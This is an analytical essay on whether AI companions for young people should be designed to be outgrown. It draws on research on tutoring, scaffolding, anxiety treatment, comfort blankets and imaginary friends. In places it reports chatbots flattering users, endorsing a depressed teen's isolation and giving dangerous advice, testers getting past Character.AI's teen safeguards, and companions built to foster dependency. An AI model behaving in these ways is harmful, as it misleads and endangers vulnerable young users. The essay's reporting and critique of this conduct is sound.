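A company also influences a child's development whether or not anyone makes it responsible for doing so. Ambrose cites a study in which people preferred flattering AI models even when the models gave bad advice, and treats this as a reason to let users have them. Supporters of fading think the same finding shows that users' preferences are a poor guide. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites research in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. If one conversation can do that, a companion that sides with a 13-year-old in every quarrel is already influencing how she handles conflict.

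This reply is persuasive about flattery, but it doesn't fully establish the case for fading, because a rule against flattery would be one more limit. Supporters of fading still have to show that a company can do good by actively pursuing a child's independence, which is more ambitious than asking it to stop doing harm.

### No companions before 18

The Jed Foundation and Common Sense Media both believe that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports tests that Common Sense Media ran with specialists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab on Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products. Testers easily obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and got around the safety measures Character.AI had added for teenagers. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that companions are "designed to create emotional attachment and dependency".

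The Jed Foundation's *Why AI Companions Are Risky*, addressed to teenagers, raises the same concern that companions get in the way of learning to deal with people. It also objects to companions pretending to care: "You don't need a machine to care about you". The foundation advises young adults to avoid companions too, but accepts some uses of ordinary AI tools, such as suggesting journal topics.

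According to Children and Screens, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager on ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, companions and therapy bots, and proposed a series of bad ideas. Four of the ten supported dropping out of high school, and nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without seeing anyone. Ten products are a small sample and newer models may do better, but supporting a month of isolation is nearly the opposite of what a companion designed to be outgrown should do.

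A fading companion would still expose a child to these risks. A dangerous reply in the second week does harm even if the company plans for the companion to fade in the second year. The child would also have to rely on the companion before it could withdraw, so the design would create some of the need it is later meant to reduce. Never giving the child a companion would avoid creating that need.

Fading could also make the product look respectable. A mother who would refuse her son Character.AI might agree to an app that promised to teach him independence, much as low-tar cigarettes once reassured smokers who might otherwise have quit. And some young users doubt they could taper off. Futurism's *Big Changes* quotes a self-described minor who had tried and failed to quit Character.AI and who said of its decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s that "having it taken away is for the better."

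Supporters of fading can point out that some opponents' advice is conditional. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that companies "can build better" and that children should not use companions "until there are stronger safeguards". A companion that passed demanding safety tests might meet that condition. It would not resolve the Jed Foundation's objection that companions pretend to care, since no safeguard can make the care real.

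A ban would also fail to protect many young people. Common Sense Media's own testers easily got around age checks, and a ban on companion apps would not stop a teenager from confiding in ChatGPT. Virginia's commission concluded that, for policy purposes, it makes little sense to separate companions from general chatbots that people use for company. If teenagers will use these chatbots anyway, their design matters. The Jed Foundation seems to accept part of this, because it gives safety advice to those who already use companions. Teenagers would also still have the needs that led them to companions, and Clark tells parents who limit screen time that they "need to fill the vacuum".

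This reply is much stronger for a 16-year-old who already confides in a chatbot every night than for an eight-year-old. The younger child's parents can still realistically choose no companion at all, so supporters of fading would have to show that a companion designed to fade is better than none.

### What the disagreement turns on

Some of this dispute is about values. No experiment could settle whether a bond with a machine is worth having for its own sake, or how far a company may shape a child's character. But each view also relies on factual claims that could turn out to be false:

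1. **Does withdrawing help build ability?** The proposal depends on this. If a girl handles quarrels better after her companion steps back, fading has a point. If she only handles them alone and badly, the case for lasting support gets stronger.
2. **Do young people outgrow companions anyway?** If nearly all of them do, there is little reason to make companies design for it, and limits may be enough.
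3. **Do companions raise young people's need for them?** If they make lonely teenagers less willing to approach others, lasting support could prolong the loneliness it is meant to relieve, and a ban becomes more attractive. If they make approaching people easier, a ban would take away something useful.
4. **Do endings harm?** A bioethicist quoted in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* feared that some children might harm themselves when Character.AI closed its chats to minors. Serious harm from endings would count against fixed lifespans and sudden bans, but also against letting children become attached in the first place.
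5. **Can anyone hold a company to the goal?** If outsiders can't tell a companion that builds independence from one that merely advertises it, parents and regulators would do better with rules they can check, such as a time limit or a minimum age.

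## Whether withdrawing help builds ability: evidence from teaching and parenting

The argument that AI companions should aim to be outgrown, as good teachers and parents do, holds only if stepping back makes children more capable. Researchers have tested this in lessons and in treatment for childhood anxiety, and the results are more mixed than we would expect from the comparison.

### A tutor and a wooden pyramid

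The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that testing children on their own misses part of what they can do. Two girls may both fail a puzzle alone, but one may solve it after a few hints while the other still can't. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with an adult or a more capable peer. He thought teaching did the most good in this zone.

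In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described this kind of help in detail in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*. A single tutor taught preschool children to build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks, which was too hard for them to do alone. She let each child play with the blocks first, then left as much of the building to the child as she could. When a child got stuck, she generally tried spoken help before showing the child what to do. The youngest children often ignored what she said and needed to see the blocks put together. Slightly older ones could use a spoken correction, and the oldest mainly wanted her to check their work.

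Wood, Bruner and Ross called this help scaffolding and listed six things the tutor did. She got the child interested, simplified the task, kept the child working towards the goal, pointed out what mattered, controlled the child's frustration and demonstrated how to do the task. Education writer Carl Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that half of these are about motivation. Emotional support was therefore part of scaffolding from the beginning, which makes the idea easier to apply to a companion.

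In a 2010 review of later research, Janneke van de Pol, Monique Volman and Jos Beishuizen identified three parts of scaffolding: fitting help to the learner, fading it, and handing over responsibility for the task. A teacher can do one of these without the others. A father who ties a little less of his son's shoelaces each morning is fading his help, but he hasn't handed over responsibility if the boy still waits to be told to put his shoes on. Similarly, a companion might write less and less of a girl's messages while still deciding which ones she should answer. Şahin's advice on children's learning tools cites this review.

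### Doing better with help and doing better afterwards

In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguished effects *with* a tool, which are improvements in what someone can do while using it, from effects *of* a tool, which are changes in the person that remain after she stops using it. For example, a driver with satellite navigation finds her way around a strange town much faster than she would without it, but a year later she may still not know the streets.

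When a companion helps a 14-year-old write an apology that her friend accepts, the result is an effect with the companion. An effect of the companion is a gain in her unaided ability, so that she makes the next apology better without it. The proposal is about the second kind. People who favour lasting support can be satisfied with the first, just as people can be satisfied with glasses that don't improve their eyesight.

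In a 2004 article on scaffolding and technology, Roy Pea treated fading as a necessary part of scaffolding. If the help is permanent, the person and the tool are doing the job together, which he called distributed intelligence. He did not think that was always worse, but he wanted researchers to be clear about which of the two they were studying and to have evidence that the learner could not already do the task alone. By that standard, a companion that drafts messages a girl could easily have written herself is not scaffolding her writing, even if it later stops.

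### Whether fading itself matters

A small experiment from 1978 convinced many people that adjusting help improves learning. David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton compared four ways of teaching children a construction task like the pyramid. In one, the tutor gave more help after a failure and less after a success. In the others, the tutor demonstrated the task, gave only spoken instructions, or alternated between the two. Children whose help was adjusted by the rule did far better when they later tried the task alone. Hendrick notes that there were only 32 children, eight in each group, and that the reported effects ranged from 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. Effects that large are very rare in education, and small samples often produce exaggerated ones.

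In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), including Van de Pol, publicly registered their plans and then repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Their tutors followed the instructions about as well as the original ones (68.9% of the time, compared with 70%), and the lessons took about as long. This time, children taught by the rule did no better alone than the others. Hendrick reports that three of the four groups did about as well as their counterparts in 1978. The group taught by the rule did not match its counterpart, because the eight children in the original had been unusually active and had tried the task far more often, perhaps simply because they were keener.

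The failed replication does not show that scaffolding is useless, as Smit herself says of her study in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*. She says good help depends on timing and dosage in ways a simple rule misses. She also told Hendrick that many of the three-year-olds lost attention, so older children might respond differently. The experiment tested adjustments within one lesson, whereas a companion would withdraw over months. But the replication does count against the most obvious rule to program into a companion, helping more when a teenager fails and less when she succeeds.

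Hendrick quotes Wood as having once thought that when to help was "a relatively straightforward issue", but Wood came to doubt that anyone could say in advance. The urge to help appears very early, though knowing how long to let someone struggle is much harder. *Development of Helping and Tutoring Skills in Children* (Wood, 2021) describes toddlers who had learned to get a cookie out of a transparent tube and spontaneously helped a newcomer who couldn't.

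There is far more evidence on scaffolding by computers, such as hints and prompts in educational software. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2017) combined 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with learners from primary school to adulthood. On average, scaffolding improved learning by 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about two-thirds of the students who had no scaffolding.

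The researchers then compared scaffolding that changed over time with scaffolding that stayed the same:

| How the help changed | Outcomes | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only decreased (fading) | 12 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| It only increased | 62 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| It could do either | 43 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| It did not change | 216 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

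Fading has the highest average, but that average comes from only 12 outcomes, and the differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. Students learned from scaffolding whether or not it faded.

It also made no detectable difference whether the software changed its help in response to a student's performance, on a fixed timetable or when the student chose. The same group's earlier work had suggested otherwise. In *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, which covered 35 studies, help that adapted to performance beat help that faded on a fixed timetable. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found that even help that never faded did better than help that faded on a fixed timetable. Yet in the full analysis, fixed timetables had the highest average effect, 0.62, compared with 0.47 for help that adapted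 to performance. Only 13 outcomes involved a fixed timetable, which is too few to support an argument for or against a companion that ends on a set date.

This finding weakens the claim that withdrawing help builds ability but doesn't refute it. The analysis compared different experiments, and those with fading may have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the material. It also measured only cognitive outcomes, so it couldn't show whether students whose help faded became more confident or more willing to start a problem alone. Still, if students learn as much from help that shrinks as from help that doesn't, a companion could reduce its help for other reasons, such as a girl's growing attachment to it, without necessarily teaching her less.

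### Practising with a chatbot and then working without one

Educational software of the kind Belland and colleagues reviewed usually helps with a set task. A general chatbot is closer to the companions young people use, because it will do the whole task if asked. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. Some students used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning by guiding students towards an answer. A control group practised without AI. All the students then took an exam without it.

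During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access to AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he hadn't expected AI to harm learning.

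Both chatbots appeared to teach mathematics well during practice, but students' performance with them was a poor guide to what they learned. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting it to solve problems they needed to work through themselves. A companion that writes a teenager's side of every difficult conversation could have the same effect, even if all her conversations go well in the meantime.

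However, the experiment did not test fading, because neither chatbot gradually reduced its help before both groups lost access all at once. It shows that the kind of help matters and that a tool can leave people worse off than if they had never used it, but not that withdrawing help repairs the damage. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented a loss, but they did not make students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did, so the result falls short of the proposal's goal.

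Giving hints can also go wrong, particularly for students who are already struggling. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week study in which 157 eighth-graders at a South Korean middle school used WriteAid, a chatbot the researchers built for English lessons. At the teacher's request, it gave hints and step-by-step guidance instead of finished sentences. Two or three weeks after each writing task, the pupils wrote an essay on the same topic without help from AI or the teacher.

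In the autumn, 86.2% of the sentences that the low-scoring group built with the chatbot were grammatically correct. But when they wrote alone, these pupils correctly reproduced only 14.0% of such sentences, compared with 37.8% for the middle group and 65.8% for the high-scoring group.

The hints also frustrated low-scoring pupils, who expressed annoyance or confusion about 11 times per writing task, compared with about four times for high-scoring pupils. Many kept answering "I don't know" when the chatbot prompted them towards a solution, and one told it, "You do it." High-scoring pupils mostly asked it for single words or to check their work. Low-scoring pupils more often asked it to write part or all of a sentence, the skill they were supposed to be practising. Myung and colleagues conclude that step-by-step help discouraged weaker pupils and made them more reliant on the chatbot.

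That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The analysis of what pupils asked for and how they reacted uses the chats of 15 pupils, five from each group. The researchers also sorted pupils into groups by their scores on the unaided essay, so we would expect the low-scoring group to remember fewer correct sentences in it. No class did the same tasks without the chatbot, and these pupils might have become just as discouraged with a dictionary, especially near the end of a 45-minute lesson. The study shows that hints can frustrate the people who most need help, but it can't establish that hints made them more reliant.

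*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, is more encouraging. Its AI mentor also withheld answers, and focused on strategy and reflection under clear safety rules. The study concludes that AI designed this way can help students manage their own learning, though it calls for longer follow-ups. Since both systems withheld answers, the difference in results may be due to what they offered instead, or to how much time students had.

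In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. Drawing on the case of the Korean pupils, they argue that withholding answers is not the same as fading, and that what matters is whether a system can reduce its help as a young person's ability grows. Their review included several attempts to build scaffolding into AI tools, but none of the studies tested whether young people became less reliant on AI over time. So the main claim behind a companion that aims to be outgrown remains untested, even for schoolwork.

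### When the help is comfort

A teenager who messages a companion at midnight usually wants to feel better, and a hint may not help her much. The closest evidence on withdrawing emotional support comes from research on anxious children and their parents.

Parents of anxious children often arrange family life around the child's fears. A mother may lie beside her son until he falls asleep, or answer the same worried question ten times before school. Psychologists call this accommodation. It calms the boy quickly, but he never finds out whether he could have managed without it, so he needs it again the next time.

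Eli Lebowitz, a psychologist at Yale, developed SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), a treatment that reduces accommodation. The therapist meets with the parents, not the child. Parents choose something they do to accommodate the child's fear, tell the child how they will change it, and keep to the plan. They also learn to respond to the child's distress by accepting that the fear is real and expressing confidence that the child can cope with it. A mother might tell her son that she knows the dark frightens him and that she is sure he can handle it, and then say good night.

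In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (2020), Lebowitz and colleagues randomly assigned families of children with anxiety disorders to SPACE or to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the child works directly with a therapist and practises facing fears. Children in the SPACE group improved about as much as those in the therapy group, without seeing a therapist themselves. Accommodation fell in both groups, but further in the SPACE group.

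The SPACE trial is the best evidence that withdrawing emotional help can be good for a child. But it compared two treatments and had no untreated group, so it can't show how much the children would have improved anyway. SPACE also teaches parents to be supportive while holding back, and the trial did not separate the two, so it doesn't show that parents could have achieved the same by simply refusing to come when called.

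*The Dependency Paradox in Close Relationships* (2007), a study of adult couples by the psychologist Brooke Feeney, seems to point the other way. Feeney asked couples about their relationships, watched them talk in a laboratory, varied the help people received from their partners during a task, and followed couples for some months to see how they pursued their own goals. People whose partners accepted their dependence, for example by responding sensitively to their distress, generally functioned more independently. Feeney's explanation is that an accepting partner serves as a secure base.

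Much of this evidence is correlational. Feeney could not randomly assign people to accepting partners, and it may be easier to accept the needs of someone who doesn't have many. Still, her findings seriously challenge the view that people become independent mainly by losing support.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different behavior. Parents in SPACE stop helping a child avoid what he fears, but they go on acknowledging the fear. A partner who accepts dependence, in Feeney's sense, responds to distress and can do so without taking over. Suppose a girl dreads phoning a friend she has hurt. Her father can sit with her beforehand, tell her that anyone would be nervous, and leave her to make the call. He would be accommodating her fear if he made the call for her, and failing to accept her dependence if he left the room because she ought to be able to manage.

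A companion could, in principle, follow the father's example by no longer composing a girl's replies while staying as warm as before when she is upset. This favours the version of the proposal that reduces help one skill at a time. Neither study gives a reason to wind down the whole relationship. Feeney's findings are a reason not to, because a companion that became colder or harder to reach would withdraw the security that seems to make people bolder.

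Sometimes, though, comforting a child is itself the accommodation. If a boy asks every night whether his friends secretly hate him, SPACE would have his parents acknowledge the worry and stop answering the question. Lebowitz and colleagues worked with diagnosed children whose parents could consult a therapist. A companion would have to distinguish such a habit from real trouble using only the child's messages.

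### How far the findings carry over to companions

The distinction between effects with a tool (how well someone does while using it) and effects of a tool (what they can do afterward without it) carries over best to AI companions, because it doesn't depend on what someone is learning. If students can more than double their practice grades with a chatbot and do no better in the exam, then a series of quarrels handled well with a companion's help is weak evidence that a teenager has learned to handle quarrels. Someone would have to see how she manages without the companion.

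A companion may not be able to fit its help to a young person as well as a good tutor can. The tutor in the pyramid study could see the blocks, and a mathematics tutor can check whether an answer is right. A companion usually hears one side of a quarrel and may never learn how it ended. If a girl says her friend has forgiven her, she may have apologised well, or her friend may have decided that it wasn't worth arguing. Even experienced teachers who can watch the child find it hard to time their help, and a companion has much less information.

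Young people can also replace a companion more easily than a tutor or a parent. Students in the mathematics exam could not open another chatbot, and a boy cannot replace his mother when she stops lying beside him at night. But if his companion declines to reassure him, he can try a different one within a minute. He could even ask a companion for the reassurance that his parents, on a therapist's advice, had stopped giving him, which would undo part of their work.

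Feeney's results are the hardest to apply to AI companions. Her couples were adults who had chosen each other, and each partner could expect to need support at some point. When a man gives up his evening to comfort his girlfriend, she learns that she matters to him. An AI companion responds the same way to everybody and gives up nothing, so its acceptance may not make a teenager braver. It may if getting an answer when she is frightened is enough, but research on couples can't show whether it is.

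Most of the classroom studies measured what students could do entirely alone, whereas the proposal also counts turning to other people as success. A companion's effect on a girl's other relationships therefore matters as much as her own skill. In the Korean lessons, Myung and colleagues saw pupils ask the chatbot questions they would once have asked stronger classmates, and pupils who already disliked speaking up spoke up even less. Because the chatbot improved everyone's work, the teacher also found it harder to notice who was struggling. An aunt could similarly miss that her niece is struggling if the niece gets through every evening with a companion's help and seems fine at breakfast.

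## Whether comfort objects and imaginary friends are outgrown, and how AI companions differ

Most children give up their comfort blankets without anyone deciding when they should, whereas tutors and parents have to judge when to step back. If an AI companion is more like a blanket than a tutor, its designers may not need to plan for it to become less needed, because young people will stop using it when they are ready.

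### Winnicott's theory

The English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott introduced the term "transitional object" in 1953 in *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (reprinted in Winnicott, 1958). A transitional object is the first thing a baby treats as its own, often the corner of a blanket or a bundle of wool, which becomes vital at bedtime and protects the baby against anxiety. One boy adopted the stitched end of a blanket at five or six months and named it "Baa". Whenever someone gave it to him, he sucked it and calmed down, and if it was near bedtime he fell asleep within minutes.

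A baby can hold, chew or throw a blanket whenever he likes, but he can't make his mother come. In Winnicott's account, the baby assumes rights over the object and the adults accept this. The object has to survive his love and his rage, and it must never change "unless changed by the infant". Mothers let it get dirty and smelly because washing it could destroy its value to him.

Over several years the object loses its meaning without anyone having to forbid it, as the child's interests spread into play and later into things like art and religion. "It is not forgotten and it is not mourned," Winnicott wrote. An 11-year-old called Angus told Winnicott that he had given a purple rabbit to his brother because the rabbit was naughty. Angus said it still visited him and he liked its visits. Winnicott thought the need for an old object could return for a time if a child felt deprived.

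In Winnicott's account, the mother gradually reduces her help, but the blanket doesn't become less available. She begins by meeting almost all of her baby's needs, and meets them less completely as he becomes able to cope with frustration. Winnicott thought that a baby could be worse off if his mother went on responding perfectly for too long, because perfect responses resemble magic and keep her from becoming real to the baby.

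Winnicott supported his theory with cases, including a table of seven children from one family. Much of the theory is very hard to test because a six-month-old can't say what a blanket means to him. Researchers can more easily find out whether blankets comfort children and when children stop using them.

### What a blanket does for a child

In the encyclopedia article *Security Objects* (updated 2018), the psychologist Richard Passman describes a 1975 experiment in which he and a colleague put young children in an unfamiliar playroom with their mother, their blanket, a favourite hard toy or nothing. Children who were attached to their blanket played and explored as well with it as other children did with their mothers, and better than those who had a hard toy or nothing. But children who weren't attached to the blanket they brought coped relatively badly, so a soft cloth was not enough by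 itself.

In *The Presence of Security Blankets or Mothers (or Both) Affects Distress*, Ybarra, Passman and Eisenberg (2000) randomly assigned 64 three-year-olds to have four routine medical procedures with their mother, their blanket, both or neither. For children attached to a blanket, it reduced distress as much as their mother did, measured by behaviour and physical signs such as heart rate. Having both was no better than having one. Passman notes that the blanket can be less effective than the mother in particularly threatening situations.

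Attachment to a blanket doesn't seem to mean that something is wrong between mother and child. In *Attachment to Soft Objects*, Van IJzendoorn, Goossens and colleagues (1983) watched how 66 Dutch two-year-olds reacted when their mothers left the room and came back. Overall, securely attached children were about as likely as anxious ones to have a comfort object. *Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets* (2004), a study of 67 toddlers, found no link either. But among toddlers who tended to avoid their mothers, those attached to a blanket stayed longer in an unfamiliar playroom without them.

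In these experiments, a blanket counted as helpful if the child played, explored or put up with a medical examination. An AI companion would pass a similar test if a nervous 13-year-old went to a party because she had it in her pocket, and fail if she stayed at home to talk to it.

### How many children have one, and when they stop

Passman and Halonen asked the mothers of 690 American children how attached their children were to various things (*A Developmental Survey of Young Children's Attachments to Inanimate Objects*, 1979). At 18 months, 60% of the children had at least a mild attachment to a blanket. The figure was 57% at 39 months, 40% at four years and 16% at five and a quarter.

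The survey covered different children at each age, so it didn't follow anyone giving up a blanket. Some of the decline may also have been involuntary. Passman writes that in the 1970s many people still saw blankets as a sign of insecurity, and that adults often took them away, sometimes by force.

*Treasured objects in school-aged children* (1981) suggests that most children give up comfort objects on their own. It uses data from the parents of 171 middle- and upper-class children aged 9 to 13. Of these, 54% had been attached to an object in infancy, and about half of those had kept it until they were 9. The parents felt they had played little direct part in their child giving it up. Children who still used one after age 9 behaved no differently from those who had never had one.

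Memories of these objects are unreliable, though. Passman cites research in which college students and their mothers disagreed in 24% of cases about whether the student had ever had one.

Live Science's *Even Grown-Ups Need Security Blankets* describes a 1986 study of 230 middle-school students. At 13 or 14, 21% of the girls and 12% of the boys still used a comfort object, but 73% of the girls and 45% of the boys knew where theirs was. Many had stopped using the object without forgetting it, which is close to what Winnicott described.

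Comfort objects are much more common in some places than in others. Passman gives most of the figures below, and Van IJzendoorn and colleagues cite the Dutch survey.

| Children | Share with a comfort object |
|---|---|
| Foreign children living in Rome | 62% |
| United States | 60% |
| Netherlands | 57% |
| Korean-born children living in the United States | 34% |
| Italian children in Rome | 31% |
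| Korea | 18% |
| London | 16% |
| Rural Italy | 5% |

Researchers have defined attachment to an object in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues point to research suggesting that children rarely become attached to objects in cultures where someone is always available, even at night. If so, whether a child needs a substitute depends partly on who else is there. Similarly, a teenager who messages an AI companion at midnight might need it less if she shared a room with her sister.

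### Teenagers who still use one

Erkolahti and Nyström (2009), in *The prevalence of transitional object use in adolescence*, asked Finnish pupils whether they kept a special item with them when they slept or travelled. The 992 who answered were 14 and a half on average, and 37% of the girls and 18% of the boys said they did. Most of these girls named a soft toy, but about half of these boys named something else, such as a book or a pen, so some of the items may have had little to do with comfort.

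Pupils with a comfort object had slightly more depressive symptoms than the others, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in sadness was clearer, with scores of 0.20 and 0.12. Erkolahti and Nyström also cite an earlier study of somewhat older adolescents, in which the 22% who were attached to an object had more psychiatric symptoms and lower wellbeing.

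Other studies have found similar links. *Transitional object use in adolescence* (Erkolahti, Nyström and colleagues, 2016) used the Finnish data again and found that pupils with frequent aches and pains or poor emotional health were more likely to use a comfort object. *Transitional Object Use, Attachment and Help Seeking Behaviour in Taiwanese Adolescents* (Stagg and Li, 2019) surveyed 723 young people aged about 14 and found that 37% still used one. Those who did were less likely to have secure attachments or to think well of seeking professional help.

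These studies don't show that teddy bears harm teenagers, because they all recorded object use and state of mind at the same time and so can't show which came first. Erkolahti and colleagues suggest that the object may soothe pain, in which case the distress could lead teenagers to use it. Something else could also cause both, as when a boy whose parents are separating feels sad and takes his old rabbit to bed. To find out whether the object does any harm, researchers would have to follow teenagers over time or compare similar teenagers with and without one. The same problem would arise if lonely teenagers turned out to use AI companions more than others do.

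Sometimes an object even helps a teenager talk to people. Erkolahti and Nyström describe a therapeutic unit for severely disturbed teenage boys where the staff started "teddy-bear groups". Boys who were too withdrawn to speak to anyone communicated through their bears at first, and gradually began to speak as themselves. However, the staff planned this and took part in it.

### Imaginary friends

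An imaginary friend is more like a chatbot than a blanket is, because it answers, although the child has to make up the answers. About two-thirds of children have had an imaginary friend by age seven.

Most friendships with imaginary companions seem to end in childhood. In a group of 152 middle-school pupils at high risk of behaviour problems, 44 had had an imaginary companion at some point, and 31 of them no longer did. The 13 who still had one used more positive ways of coping, but their classmates liked them less and their parents reported more problem behaviour. By the end of high school, however, they were better adjusted than the others. Most people would have expected the opposite from the early results, though 13 children are too few to prove much.

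*Childhood imaginary companionship and mental health in adolescence* (1999) is less encouraging. The 17.6% of its subjects who recalled having had an imaginary companion were more distressed, coped with stress in less mature ways and had kept comfort objects for longer, though the study doesn't present imaginary companions as a sign of mental illness. Since 17.6% is far below two-thirds, many people may forget their imaginary companions, and those who remember may not be typical.

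Some teenagers address a diary to an imaginary friend, as Anne Frank did with "Kitty". But *Close friendship and imaginary companions in adolescence* (Seiffge-Krenke, 1993) reports that adolescents prefer close friends of their own sex to imaginary companions. In a later overview, Seiffge-Krenke (2000) describes five functions that imaginary companions can serve for children and teenagers, and emphasises that these companions can help them develop.

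### Where an AI companion differs

| | Blanket | Imaginary friend | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | No | Yes, with answers the child thinks up | Yes, with answers from a model |
| Remembers | No | Only what the child remembers | Often, across many conversations |
| Starts contact | No | Only in the child's imagination | Sometimes |
| Changes | Through wear and washing | As the child imagines it differently | When the company updates it |
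| Earns money from continued use | No | No | Often |

An AI companion's replies may matter most for whether a young person outgrows it. A blanket offers a 12-year-old nothing it didn't offer her as a toddler, which is probably one reason she loses interest in it. An AI companion can discuss dinosaurs with her at 6 and job interviews at 17. Winnicott thought that new interests draw a child away from the blanket, but an AI companion can take part in each new interest.

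An imaginary friend can also change as a child grows, but only if she makes the effort. The conversation stops when she gets bored with inventing her friend's side of it, whereas a chatbot could still produce more.

The most obvious obstacle to outgrowing an AI companion is that it can start conversations. A child can give up a blanket just by leaving it in a drawer, but a companion might still send a message asking how a maths test went. One user interviewed in Eom and Renner's *Interpersonalized Affordances* (2026) had a companion that could start conversations by asking about the user's day or returning to an earlier topic.

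Memory probably also makes a companion harder to outgrow, though this is less certain. Another of Eom and Renner's participants, who had lost someone they loved, found it comforting that the chatbot had stored a memory of interacting with that person, which a new app could not offer. But children outgrow old toys even though those toys also have a history that no new toy can match.

Updates to an AI companion are more likely to break an attachment than to prolong it. Medical Xpress' *Why children love their security blankets* (2007) describes Laurel, who lost a toy called Mouse. Someone knitted her a copy from a photograph. Laurel was delighted with it but noticed the difference, and never became as attached to it. A teenager might react the same way to a companion that keeps its name but gets a new model. She may well lose her attachment, but she won't have outgrown it, because the company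 decided when to update, whether or not she was ready.

A toy company earns nothing extra when a child sleeps with the same bear for a sixth year. But a company that earns money from teenagers' use of its AI companion has a reason to build features that keep them using it.

Young people may also start using an AI companion much later than a blanket. American children's attachment to blankets falls steeply before they start school, while Common Sense Media found that use of chatbots of any kind roughly doubles between the ages of 9 and 13. Nobody knows whether teenagers outgrow something they took up at 13 as readily as children outgrow something they have had since infancy.

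The French psychiatrist Serge Tisseron is more pessimistic. He told Worldcrunch that designers build a digital companion so that someone who starts interacting with it "can never detach themselves from it". Some companies may want that, but the claim overstates what happens, at least for adults.

### Adults who stopped, and adults who went further

In November 2025, Eom and Renner recruited 20 adults through Reddit forums about AI companions and interviewed them. The participants had used companions for four months to five years.

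The user who compared a companion to a successful therapy had talked to a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after realising that "I can do it on my own". Another user no longer needed a chatbot to have a persona to work through their feelings, so had largely stopped giving chatbots one. A third was using Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, to get through a stressful period and expected to stop afterwards. The married user who still liked to check on a companion was much like a 14-year-old who no longer sleeps with her blanket but still knows where it is.

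Other participants became more involved, like the one with the new healthcare job. Another began with simple tasks, such as asking for a cookie recipe, and eventually relied on several chatbots for emotional support. In these accounts, the people who stopped had often come with a particular problem, while those who became more involved had started casually. This is weak evidence because it comes from so few people, but many teenagers also start casually, with homework.

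The study covered no minors and relied on people's memories. It also recruited from forums about AI companions, so it probably missed many people who had lost interest and left. These limits mean it can't show how often adults outgrow their companions, let alone how often teenagers do. But it shows that some adults can stop by themselves, even with a product that replies and remembers.

### Whether to leave the young person to finish alone

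The research on comfort objects does not support taking them away. Children stop using them at very different ages, and those who stop late seem to behave much like the rest. Passman sees no justification for removing a blanket, and notes that adults often did so just when it could have helped. If companions worked like blankets, it would be best to let young people stop using them in their own time, rather than winding down the whole relationship or ending it on a fixed date.

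But a child can stop using a companion on her own only if nothing pulls her back, so the comparison with comfort blankets is a good argument for making companions more like them. Such a companion would never message first or protest when she left, and it would change only if she changed it. It would still be there if she had a bad week at 16, and the company would not have to judge whether she was ready to stop.

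Comparing AI companions to comfort blankets is less useful for deciding how a companion should reply, because blankets don't give advice. A companion that gives advice takes on part of a parent's role, so a better model is the mother Winnicott described, who gradually leaves more to her child. Winnicott was writing about babies, though, so the research on teaching and childhood anxiety is better evidence for changing the kind of help a companion gives.

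Someone would also have to notice if a young person was not outgrowing their AI companion. Tisseron suggests asking whether these products replace people or help us live better with one another. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion every night and sees her friends at weekends may be no worse off than a Finnish girl with a soft toy. If she has stopped seeing her friends, it would be risky to wait for her to outgrow the companion.

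## Whether today's companions raise or lower young people's need for them

An AI companion might increase a young person's need for it by being so warm and easy to talk to that they turn to it more often each month. It might also reduce that need by helping them get on with the people around them. The clearest way to find out would be to give companions to a randomly chosen group of young people and compare them with the rest for several years. The best experiments so far lasted about a month and involved only adults.

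### A month with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything they liked. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had.

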